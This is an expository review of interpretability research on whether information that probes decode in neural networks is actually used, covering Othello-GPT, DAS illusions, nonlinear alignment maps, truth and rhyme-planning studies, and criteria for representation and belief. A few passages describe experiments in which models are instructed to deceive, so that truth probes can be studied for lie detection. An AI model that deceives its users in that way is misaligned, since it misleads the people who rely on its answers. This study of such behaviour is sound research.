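Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output matched an altered board. The model's predictions then largely followed the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. This is good evidence that the probe had not merely reconstructed the board from the list of moves, because the list did not change. A removal test could have shown only that the model's predictions got worse.

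Their successful probes were nonlinear, and linear probes did much worse at telling black from white. This suggested the model stored the board in a complicated form. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and that a linear probe can read this. Adding a multiple of the relevant direction to the activation also changed the model's predictions.

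Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A disc is black when m and t are equal, so mt = +1. This has the same form as property C in the toy network, so no linear probe can read whether a disc is black from m and t, which is why the labels matter so much. The "mine" and "theirs" labels also suit the task because the rule for legal moves refers only to the player's own discs and the opponent's, so a model that uses these labels can treat Black's turns and White's turns alike.

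The edits in these experiments did not copy a value from another game, so they may have created activations that no game would produce. Copying a value from another input can cause the same problem, as a network with three hidden units shows.

### A swap that works through an idle part of the network

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes in a number x, computes the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. h₁ carries x but has no effect on the output. h₂ could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

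Now suppose we swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ alone. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x′ = 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 times v to the base. This increases both h₁ and h₂ by 2 and gives the activation (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if we had replaced h₃. In general, the new activation is

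((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is

2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The interchange accuracy is 100%. But swapping h₁ alone does nothing, because the output does not depend on it, and swapping h₂ alone replaces zero with zero. The combined swap works because the difference in h₁ makes h₂ nonzero, and h₂ then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *causally disconnected* and h₂ *dormant*. The DAS objective depends only on the final output, so it does not favour h₃ over this combination.

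They argue that the same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the park, John handed the ball to" with the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that the model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Replacing that position with the opposite one should make the model prefer "John" to "Mary".

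Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search two places for a direction that carries the position. The first was the MLP in layer 8, which earlier experiments had found contributes little to the task. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers and combines them into 768, which it adds to the token's vector. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activation therefore have no effect on anything that follows. The second place was the residual stream, which is the token's vector itself, after layer 8.

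The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference.

| Part replaced | Reduction in preference for the right name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
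| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the MLP's whole activation made the model slightly *more* confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream has neither problem. Every direction there is connected to some later layer, so for this comparison the disconnected part is what three name-copying attention heads cannot read. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that these directions reveal something the MLP had learned.

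They expect to find misleading directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead, since every earlier component's contribution to a token's vector passes through it. They also recommend confirming the results by means other than the final output.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The test for an illusion is to remove the disconnected part of a direction and see whether the effect survives. They argue that by this test, directions that everyone accepts would also count as illusions.

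Their example is h₃ in the small network. Since the output is 2h₂ + h₃, only the component of an activation along (0, 2, 1) affects it. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is parallel to (0, 2, 1), and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which is disconnected. If we swap from 5 into 1 using only (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would classify the obviously correct direction as an illusion.

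This calculation depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues seem to be mistaken in saying that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss even larger. The rescaled swap produces the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. But removing the disconnected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same line, so with rescaling the misleading direction also passes the test. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. Either way, the test cannot identify the right direction in this network. In GPT-2's MLP, the part of the activation that affects the output has up to 768 dimensions instead of one, so the test can distinguish directions there.

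We also can't reject the swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 just because no input produces the activation (3, 2, 1). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. The first swap gives h₂ a value it never has, while the second only combines familiar values in a new way, but this difference depends on treating h₁, h₂ and h₃ as the natural units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable rotation of the activation puts the misleading direction in the role of h₃. Their case for calling the GPT-2 result an illusion therefore depends on the claim that MLPs and attention heads are natural units of explanation.

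Wu and colleagues also dispute that DAS found anything in GPT-2's MLP. They measure success by how often the answer changes, and consider an interchange accuracy of 4% a failure for a model that does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. They argue that a large reduction in log-odds can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds halve but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that halves the log-odds is important even if it cannot change the answer alone. On average, GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would bring that down to between 6 and 7 to 1. This effect is real but much weaker than that of the residual stream direction.

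Makelov and colleagues reported a similar illusion for facts, where a swap made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to this experiment. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The new answer, "Rome", was also the model's normal answer to the source input, so the result is consistent with a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer. By contrast, the adding network's answer of 12 was not the normal answer to either input.

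Whether we call the effect an illusion matters little, because both sides agree that a swap along one direction can have an effect that swapping the whole component does not. Such a direction is poor evidence of what the network normally relies on, because the swap makes an otherwise idle part of the network carry the information.

### An unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm

DAS, as Geiger and colleagues used it, only rotates activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the alignment be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task then counts as a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, when tested only by swaps between inputs.

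The toy network gives a sense of how this is possible. It answers "yes" if A is present, and it does this by reading a. Consider a roundabout algorithm that gives the same answers. It first works out C, whether A and B are both present or both absent, and then answers "yes" if C and B are both true or both false. To align this algorithm with the network, we can use the map

φ(a, b) = (ab, b)

The first number of the result, c = ab, is +1 if C is true and −1 if C is false. For the four activations that occur, we can reverse the map by computing a = cb.

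In one example, the base is (+1, +1) and the source is (+1, −1), and the network normally answers "yes" to both. The map turns the base into (+1, +1) and the source into (−1, −1). Replacing the base's c with the source's gives (−1, +1). Reversing the map then gives a = −1 × 1 = −1, so the network answers "no". The algorithm also answers "no", since C is now false while B is true. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs of base and source, so the interchange accuracy is 100%, although the network never computes C.

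Whether the network "uses" C depends on what we hold fixed when we change it. If we keep B the same, we have to flip a, which changes the answer, but if we keep A the same, we have to flip b, which leaves the answer unchanged. The nonlinear map changes C while keeping B the same. A swap along a fixed direction cannot do this. For any given base, its effect on a is a linear function of the source activation, but C is not a linear function of that activation, so at least one source in four gives the wrong answer.

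Sutter and colleagues' general proof rests on five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that a powerful enough map can recover the input and compute any variable from it. At every layer, each possible output must result from some activation, so that the map can turn the swapped variables back into an activation that gives the required answer. The network must be large enough to place the algorithm's variables in the right order. Finally, the network must solve the task.

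Their experiments suggest that even this last assumption may be unnecessary in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the task with two names. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names occur and then chooses the answer. With a nonlinear map, the interchange accuracy was 100% for *untrained* models of every size, whose weights were random. These models could not do the task, so the map must have performed much of the computation itself, like a probe that memorises its labels.

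The nonlinear maps also removed a difference between layers that DAS had found. In networks that compare pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in Geiger and colleagues' experiments. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy was close to perfect in every layer for the two algorithms that check whether pairs match. Even in an untrained network of this kind, accuracy reached more than 80% in the first layer.

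### Which limits make the test meaningful again?

One remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the nonlinear map's interchange accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with the same names did not reveal the problem. Makelov and colleagues' test sentences for GPT-2 had new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, so overfitting of this kind probably does not explain their misleading direction, which needs a separate check.

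Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on arbitrary labels. If the untrained network scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. Even a linear map needs this baseline, as Geiger and colleagues found when they tested DAS on untrained networks. Interchange accuracy stayed at chance for small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because DAS then had more random structure to search.

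The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps gave high interchange accuracy only as the model learned the task, starting around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% from the start. This makes linear maps look like the better guide, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formalize this intuition. The interchange accuracy of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps can do some of the task themselves.

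A linear map is the right choice only if the network stores the variable linearly. If the downstream system computed σ(4ab), it would use C, but a linear map on (a, b) would miss it. A researcher who suspects this can try maps of increasing complexity and report the accuracy of each, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to think the network stores the information linearly. "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT are good candidates, since linear probes can decode them and moving the activation along the same directions changes the predicted moves.

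## How often do decodable and used information come apart?

In Othello-GPT, a probe can read the board from the same directions that an experimenter can edit to change the predicted moves. Several studies, most from 2026, both probe for a property and edit the activations of the same model, so we can compare the two results. The agreement between them ranges from close to almost none, and a lot depends on whether the edit changed the same thing that the probe decoded.

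### A direction that separates words from pictures

Chameleon-7B is a multimodal model, trained on images as well as text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether such training affects how a model reasons when there is no image. They subtracted the model's average vector for pieces of images from its average vector for pieces of text to get a direction v. While the model worked on text-only problems, they projected v out of its activations, as in mean projection.

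The test used 250 navigation problems, where the model reads a list of movements and says whether they lead back to the start, and 250 logic problems about combinations of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Removing the direction v at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation from 42.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6 points. Removing any of 101 random directions had a less selective effect. Removing v at layer 20 had no effect, and removing it from LLaMA-7B, a similar model trained only on text, lowered navigation accuracy by only 2 points.

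A probe that read only the activation's position along v also distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts at layer 5 with 100% accuracy. So v is decodable and affects the output, but the probe decoded the kind of problem in the prompt. That is easy to decode because the two kinds use different words, and a probe on the whole activation did it with 100% accuracy at every layer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the navigation problems alone. One probe predicted whether the walker ends up ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 it was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The direction v, which matters most for navigation, predicted this poorly by itself, so it is not the direction that best reveals where the walker is.

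The drop is also oddly large. The navigation problems have two possible answers, so a model that had only lost track of the walker would be right about half the time. Chameleon-7B scored below that even before the edit, and its 14.4% afterwards suggests that the edit also disrupted how it answers these questions, perhaps by stopping it from giving a valid answer.

### Good probes, but no selective edit

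Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on BAGEL, which has one path for understanding images and another for generating them. Both feed into the same language model, and each gives its own direction between text and images. The table compares BAGEL's understanding path with Chameleon-7B. The selective effect is the change in accuracy on logic minus the change on navigation, so a positive number means the edit harmed navigation more than logic.

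| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of problem, probe on the whole activation | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Kind of problem, probe on the edited direction | 100% | 72.9% |
| Ahead or behind, probe on the whole activation | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Selective effect of removing the direction | +33.2 points | −10.9 points (not significant) |

Removing 16 directions from the understanding path, rather than one, lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 points on the controls. The single direction from BAGEL's generation path had a selective effect of +16.8 points. That edit was selective only relative to the chosen controls, since it also lowered BAGEL's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points.

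BAGEL may still use the spatial information in its understanding path. The 16 directions clearly matter for something, and removing them may have destroyed spatial information along with much else. Zhang and colleagues chose the directions by comparing text with images. Erasing the information that their probe had used to tell "ahead" from "behind" would have been a more direct test. They found no edit to this path that selectively affects spatial reasoning, but one might exist.

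Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, edited along the probe's own direction in six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in each model's training. On new data, the probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one at least 98% of the time, even after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Each edit added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction, and Xun measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was no larger than that of random directions. The edit made the right answer less likely in four of the other combinations and more likely in one.

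There are other explanations for this apparently large gap. Early in training, the largest model's own preferences separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, so there was little successful behaviour for the decoded information to support. The edit was also small. The standard edit stayed the same length while the activations' natural component along the probe's direction grew as much as 57-fold with training and model size. Xun reports that varying the edit's strength made no difference where the standard edit had failed, which partly addresses this concern. But editing along a probe's direction tests only that direction, and the model may use the same information in another form.

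Whether a model counts as using information can depend on which outcome we measure. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined information about a speaker's emotion that lies outside the directions from which the model reads off its answer. Replacing this information with that from another recording never changed the answer rate by more than about 2 percentage points. But in one model, Qwen2-Audio, a replacement in the middle layers raised the score of the other recording's emotion relative to a random control. Qwen2-Audio therefore makes some use of the information if we measure scores, but almost none if we count only changed answers.

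### Which parts of a truth probe matter?

Researchers have also paired probes with edits to study whether models represent the truth of factual statements. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) identified approximately linear representations of truth and tested whether intervening on them affects behaviour. Bürger and colleagues (2024) later developed a probe that separates a statement's truth from whether it is affirmative or negated, and Long and colleagues (2025) found that instructing a model to deceive changes its truth-related representations.

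Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, built on both. They gave the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and calculated Bürger and colleagues' truth direction from its activations at layer 20. A random true statement scored higher along this direction than a random false one 98% of the time. Removing the direction changed the model's "True" or "False" answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction as a whole affects the output.

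To find out what carries the effect, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into a few features from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and then by how much a tiny change in each feature would alter the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common. That is more than the 2 to 3 expected by chance, but most of the features that the probe weights heavily are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

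They then removed different sets of 16 features. The last column shows how far each removal shifted the probe's own score, as a fraction of the score's original size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest weight in the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
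| Largest influence on the output, by the second ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The first and third rows differ because a feature with a large weight adds little to the probe's score when it is barely active. A weight of 3 and an activity of 0.1 add 0.3 to the score, while a weight of 1 and an activity of 4 add 4. Taking activity into account almost tripled the number of changed answers. The study's title therefore overstates its results. The probe had found information that the model uses, but its weights alone were not enough to identify the important features.

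The features that ranked high on both lists seem related to truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, a net loss of about 58 correct answers, so about 74 of the 90 changes must have made a correct answer wrong. If removing the features had only made the model more likely to answer "False", we would expect many more of the changes to involve false statements, most of which the model had wrongly labeled true.

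The difference between the groups was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the features that appeared on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, while removing an equal number that ranked high only in the probe changed 8.5%. These results come from one layer of one model.

Their appendix gives another reason for caution when comparing directions. They also trained ordinary logistic probes on the same task with different penalties on large weights, and all of them reached at least 98% accuracy on their training examples. But the 30 features with the largest weights in the most heavily penalised probe had only about four in common with those of the unpenalised one. Whether the model uses "the features that the probe relies on" may therefore depend on which of several equally good probes is chosen.

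### Does information about the future show a plan?

A language model writes one token at a time, yet it can end a line of verse with a suitable rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026) studied when information about the rhyme becomes available and where the model uses it in *Where's the Plan?*. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line before the models had written any of it.

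In the largest model from each of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme clearly better than a probe at the first word of the new line. The largest difference was 38 points, in Gemma-3-27B. By itself this is weak evidence of planning, because the activation at the line break takes in information from the word before it, and a probe that can detect "fright" has a good chance of guessing "night".

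Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break, at every layer, with those from a first line that ended in "fear". If a model uses the information stored there, its second line should now rhyme with "fear". They did this for five pairs of lines, with 20 attempts at each, and also replaced the activations at the rhyme word.

| Model | New rhyme after editing the line break | New rhyme after editing the rhyme word |
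|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

Edits at the line break produced the new rhyme more than 7% of the time in only one of the 14 models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. When they edited one layer at a time, the position where edits changed the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Replacing their outputs at the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing those of random heads never did. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but the models later retrieve it from the rhyme word instead.

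*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) fits with these results and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models. Maar and colleagues look for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line and for words in the second line that help lead up to the rhyme. Ma and Rui note that Maar and colleagues also found that most models keep the relevant information at the last word of the first line. A model may well prepare for a rhyme without copying it to the line break. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the edit shows that the line break carries the sound the next line must end on, but not that the model has already chosen the word.

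Stories give a model much more freedom. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had each of four models write 500 stories and another model mark the main events. They trained probes to predict whether a coming event would change a character's inner life, a relationship or the outside world. In every model, the probes did better than always guessing the same answer for at least the next four events. But beyond the next event, they did not reliably beat classifiers given only the text of the story so far. If a story is about two quarrelling sisters, their relationship is likely to change later, and a probe could predict this even if the model had planned nothing.

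For the edit, Jung and colleagues added to the activations the direction that predicted a change in a relationship, and did so the whole time the model was writing a story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction fairly strongly raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Gemma-4-31B had the most accurate probes of the four models, but in a smaller trial, both adding and subtracting the direction strongly reduced the share and often made the text incoherent. With only two models, we cannot tell whether they use the information differently or whether the edit was better suited to one of them.

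Jung and colleagues do not claim that the success in OLMo shows planning. They applied the push at every token, so it may just have made the model more inclined to write about relationships from moment to moment. To show that a model had planned an event, they would have to change the information at one point in the story and find an effect several events later.

### Information that is used but hard to decode

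A network can also depend on a direction that scores poorly when probed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the direction between text and images at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5% and hardly affected accuracy on logic puzzles. Yet a probe restricted to this direction distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts only 54.0% of the time, while probes restricted to random directions averaged 82.5%. A researcher who used probe scores to find important directions would have missed this one.

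The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe and the edit again concern different things. The direction might carry information about objects or colours, which would explain the damage from the edit but wouldn't help a probe recognise a navigation prompt. A probe on the whole activation could also tell the prompts apart perfectly, so the information needed to distinguish them was linearly decodable from other directions.

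*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a clearer case, in which networks rely on information that no linear probe can fully recover. Small recurrent networks, which update a single activation as they read each token, had to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different magnitude instead of giving each position its own directions. The paper compares this arrangement to the layers of an onion.

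A simplified version shows why this defeats a linear probe. Suppose that a network has to remember two tokens, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and that it stores them in one number:

h = 2x₁ + x₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 |

The sign of h gives the first token. The network can then subtract 2x₁, which leaves the second token. It can repeat both without error, so it uses both. But a linear probe for x₂ can only apply a single cut-off to h, and no cut-off gets more than three of the four cases right.

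Linear erasure would not give a reliable answer here either. The average of h is 1 when x₂ is +1 and −1 when x₂ is −1, and a linear edit can make these averages equal only by setting h to a constant, which would also delete the first token. An experimenter who saw the resulting damage could conclude, correctly, that the network needs x₂, but the same damage would occur if the network needed only x₁.

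The larger networks in the study, with 128 or more hidden units, stored each position in its own linear subspace. The onion may therefore arise only when a network has too few hidden units to do this, in which case it would be less common in large models. But most researchers look only for linear representations, so we would expect them to find few of any other kind.

### Why there is no overall rate

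It is tempting to count up these results and say how often decodable information goes unused. *Language Unalignability* offers a common scale that might seem to make this possible. The paper (2026) defines a gap

gap = π − ι

where π is the probe's accuracy above chance and ι is the effect of an intervention, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A gap near 1 means that the property is easy to decode and that editing it has almost no effect.

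The gap between π and ι is hard to measure because it depends on how we rescale the results. If we treat the 98% score of Tiwari and colleagues' truth direction as an accuracy, π is (0.98 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.96. Removing the direction changed 18.1% of answers, so if an effect of 1 means changing every answer, ι is 0.18 and the gap is 0.78. But the largest effect they obtained by removing any set of features was about 31%. If we take that as the maximum, ι is 0.58 and the gap falls to 0.38. The best reason to think the model uses the direction at all is that removing random features changed fewer than 1% of answers, and neither gap takes this into account.

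Counting models instead does not help much. In Ma and Rui's experiment, one of the 14 models adopted the new rhyme in at least half of the attempts when they edited the line break, and ten did when they edited the rhyme word. With a threshold of 30% instead of half, the count for the rhyme word would be twelve. Xun found 43 failures in 48 tests, but the tests covered only six closely related models, and successive versions of one model are far from independent.

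The choice of properties matters at least as much. Lasri and colleagues studied grammatical number in BERT because the task required it, while Ravichander and colleagues set out to make tense useless to their networks. An average of such studies would reflect the researchers' choices more than the behavior of neural networks. Mismatches may also be easier to publish than the less surprising finding that a model uses what a probe decodes.

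The edits also differ in quality. Canby and colleagues found that the balance between completeness and edit selectivity varies with the method and the layer, and in BERT it was best for nonlinear edits at layer 4. A weak edit at one layer and a strong edit at another could therefore give opposite results for the same property in the same model. Most of these studies do not report completeness, so some of their failed edits may be false negatives.

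To measure a meaningful rate, researchers would have to list the properties before probing for any of them, decide in advance how large an effect counts as use, and apply edits of known quality to varied models. Xun fixed his tasks and thresholds before collecting the data, but he tested only one simple kind of edit and, in the main experiment, one family of models.

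## Do tests of use settle what a state represents?

Even a well-made edit shows only that a network's output depends on the edited state. The claim that this state *represents* plural subjects also implies that it stands for that property and not another, and that it is wrong if it occurs when the subject is singular. Harding divides such claims into three criteria and proposes a test for each.

### Three criteria and an ideal ablation

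- *Information.* The pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

Harding offers these as building blocks that defenders of different theories can adapt, not as a definition of representation. She uses "task" to mean a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, such as the loss.

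The first criterion is easy to test. The activations carry the information if some probe achieves a low loss on inputs it was not trained on.

Testing for use requires an edit that reduces the information in a single activation. Harding measures this information by how certain a probe's prediction is. If a probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.98, the entropy of its prediction is 0.14 bits. If an edit lowers the probability to 0.7, the entropy rises to 0.88 bits, so the activation now carries less information relative to that probe. A probe can also give the wrong answer a probability of 0.98, so its certainty does not show that it is accurate.

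An ideal ablation turns an activation h into a new activation a(h) that meets two conditions:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every stand-in g for the target property

D(f(h)‖f(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every stand-in f for any other property

H is the entropy of a probe's prediction, and D is the KL divergence between its predictions before and after the edit. A stand-in is a successful probe that plausibly resembles how the downstream system decodes the property. The edit only has to make every stand-in for the target less certain. INLP aims to make its probes completely uncertain, which Harding considers more than is necessary.

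The second condition guards against false positives. Suppose BERT fills in the verb in "The man with the children … at us", and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". An experimenter removes information about grammatical number, and the two verbs become about equally likely, as predicted. But if the edit also scrambled information about which noun is the subject, the result is poor evidence that BERT uses number. Probes for grammatical structure could reveal this damage.

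Harding also requires the output to get worse in an expected way. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating the information about number changes these probabilities to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses this information. If the ablation changes the prediction to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

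### Correcting a mistake about "waltzes"

In Harding's example of misrepresentation, BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it did so because it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation implies that BERT would have accepted the sentence if it had classified the word correctly. An ablation would not test that directly, because it would only make the classification less certain rather than correct it.

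Harding therefore defines a correcting edit, which moves every stand-in's prediction closer to the true label and leaves other properties unchanged. An activation misrepresents a property if this edit improves the output in an expected way.

Suppose that, before the edit, a stand-in gives "noun" a probability of 0.1. Since "noun" is certainly the right label, the KL divergence from the truth is −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits. An edit that raises the probability to 0.8 reduces the divergence to 0.3 bits. If BERT's probability that the sentence is grammatical then rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the result supports the researcher's explanation. If it stays at 0.2, a mistake about "waltzes" in this activation does not explain the rejection. If "noun" was already the most probable label under the stand-ins before the edit, this activation contained no mistake to correct. The researcher would have to repeat the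 test in other parts of the network, where the result might differ.

It would also be useful to check whether the edit simply makes BERT more likely to classify any sentence as acceptable. BERT should still classify "John danced waltzes across room the" as unacceptable after the same correction, because the word order remains wrong.

An interchange intervention is less suitable for this test. The experimenter could take the activation for "waltzes" from a sentence that BERT accepts, such as "Waltzes filled the room", but would have to assume that BERT classified the word correctly there. Harding points out that such a swap tests what would happen if the component were in its state from another occasion, and that this state may also be wrong.

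Harding suggests building the correction by gradient descent on the activation itself. The experimenter adjusts a copy of the activation, h′, to reduce

L(h′) = CE(p, g(h′)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′))

where CE is the cross-entropy, p is the true label and g is a probe for part of speech. Each g_Y is a probe for some other property Y, and the weight λ_Y sets how strongly to penalise changes in its prediction. The first term corrects the mistake and the others discourage side effects, but only on properties for which somebody has trained a probe.

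### Which probes can stand in for the downstream system?

Both edits are defined using probes that stand in for the downstream system, and Harding leaves open which probes qualify. The downstream system handles information about many properties at once, so there may be no single probe that matches what it does. This problem would not arise if the system first computed an explicit label, such as "noun", and then worked only with that label.

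She provisionally proposes that a stand-in should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do as well. Requiring linearity causes a problem in the toy network that computes σ(4ab). The network uses property C (A and B both present or both absent), but no linear probe can decode C, so C has no stand-ins. Even an edit that changes nothing then trivially meets the requirement to make every stand-in less certain, and C looks unused.

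Allowing any probe, however powerful, creates the opposite problem, because a powerful probe might decode the property from traces of the input that the network ignores. An edit that made the probe's output less certain would have to disturb those traces, and could easily damage other information too.

Harding interprets Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as another way to narrow the choice of probe. A probe that can memorise arbitrary labels is a poor stand-in for the downstream system if that system does not decode the property by memorisation. That assumption needs support in each case, since a language model might well decode plurals partly by a general rule and partly by something like a list of exceptions, such as "children" and "mice".

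She recommends training several successful probes and treating them as a sample of the possible stand-ins. Another method she cites sets random parts of the activation to zero while training a probe, which makes the probe more likely to find every copy of the information. Both methods make an edit less likely to miss the form the network uses, but neither shows that any probe decodes the information as the network does.

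### What would count as a belief?

Some researchers want to know whether a language model represents statements as true or false, partly in order to detect lies. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for such a representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* The beliefs that researchers decode should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
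- *Coherence.* The beliefs should fit together. If the model gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and rewording a sentence should make little difference.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of decoding should work across different subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- *Use.* The model should use the representation in the way that beliefs guide behaviour.

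A probe's accuracy on one dataset does not show that it detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but their data contained no negated statements such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth only in the original data.

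Herrmann and Levinstein's first and last standards correspond to Harding's criteria of information and use. They see no need for a separate misrepresentation criterion, because a state that can mark statements as true or false can also mark one wrongly. Coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart in Harding's account. Labels such as "noun" cannot be joined by "and" or negated by "not" as whole statements can.

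It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses information about grammar. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If an edit pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that it used the belief. But the effect we should expect from the edit depends on what else guides the model's answers. A model trained to give bad advice could also use this belief, and the same edit would change its answers differently.

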